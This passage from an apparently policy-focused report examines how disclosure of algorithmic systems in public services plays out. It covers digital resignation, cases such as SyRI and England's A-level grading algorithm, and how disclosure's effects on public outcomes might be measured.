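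Companies may also respond to pressure in ways that do not help the public. After the United States required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much sesame than too little. This left people with the allergy fewer products to choose from. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without indicating which mattered, or relabel sensitive data instead of using less of it.

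Consumer pressure is weaker still in public services because they have no competitors. Shen and colleagues recommend standard formats, a single place to publish, and support for intermediaries who can interpret the results. These measures would help with benefits tools too, but the pressure would have to come from voters, courts or auditors instead of customers.

### Wanting control and giving up

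People who want control over their data may also do nothing because they expect nothing they try to work. Draper and Turow call this digital resignation. From the outside, it looks just like indifference or a willing exchange of data for a free service. In a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults by Turow, Draper and Michael Hennessy, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online but had come to accept that they had little.

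Draper and Turow blame companies for jargon and diversion, and also for placating people with assurances that they care about privacy and giving things misleading names. "Privacy policy", for example, is a comforting title for a document that may give a company wide freedom to share data. The survey is good evidence that resignation is common, but it cannot show how much of it companies caused. People could also become resigned because they have correctly noticed that opting out rarely works.

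Either way, disclosure could make resignation worse. Someone who learns that forty companies hold their data, and that removing it would take forty forms, knows more but may feel less able to do anything. Low complaint numbers after a disclosure are therefore poor evidence that people are content. A council could find out more by asking flagged claimants whether they thought objecting was worth it, and by counting how many objections changed a decision.

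### Who acted when systems were withdrawn

Some disclosures have helped to stop a system. In each of these cases, people with power over the organisation used the information, or a lot of angry people put pressure on it:

| System | What people learned | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's benefits tool | It unintentionally selected people by ethnicity | The city's own auditors reported it to the council | The city stopped using it |
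| The Home Office's visa tool | It sorted applicants partly by nationality | A migrants' charity and the legal campaign group Foxglove went to court | The Home Office withdrew it in August 2020, before a ruling |
| England's A-level grading algorithm | It gave nearly 40% of results a lower grade than teachers had proposed | Students, parents, schools and MPs protested | The government returned to teachers' grades within four days |

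In the A-level case, the people affected were unusually well placed to notice the problem. Students received their results on the same day, knew or could find out what their teachers had predicted, and could easily compare these with their friends. The exam regulator also published a long technical report, which was useful to statisticians, but students with lower grades than expected didn't need to read it. Benefit claimants whose payments are late usually don't know each other, so they find it much harder to discover that they share a problem.

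Refusing to disclose how a system works can also lead a court to rule against it. Dutch campaigners and a trade union sued the state over SyRI, which linked government databases to look for welfare fraud. The state would not reveal how the system's risk model worked. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check the model.

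These cases are famous because the critics won, so they are weak evidence of how often disclosure leads to change. Civio found that BOSCO was wrongly refusing people in 2019, and six years later Civio was still waiting for the code. There must also be many published records that no critic has read. To estimate a success rate, researchers would have to follow a large sample of disclosures, including unremarkable ones, and record what happened to each system.

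### Outcomes for whole publics

None of the studies above measured the social outcomes that Bates and colleagues want, such as better democratic decisions about data systems. The trust experiments measured individuals' reactions, usually within minutes of reading something. In New York, researchers counted published documents but could not tell how many there should have been, or whether hiring had become fairer. Living With Data asked people what they thought of data systems, but did not test whether publishing accounts of those systems changes public debate. BritainThinks observed people changing their minds in discussion, but only 32 of them, and none was deciding whether a real system should go ahead.

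These outcomes are hard to measure because researchers can't observe the same country with and without disclosure at the same time, and public debate has many causes besides disclosure. But they could count some parts of these outcomes, such as how often councillors question a system before approving it, how many decisions people successfully challenge, and how many systems an organisation changes or abandons after publishing a record. They could also ask a random sample of residents whether they know that a system exists and who could stop it.

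If the British government brought councils into its compulsory scheme in stages, in a random order, researchers could compare councils that had started publishing with those still waiting to join. The government would have to plan this before the first council joined, and collect the same figures from both groups.
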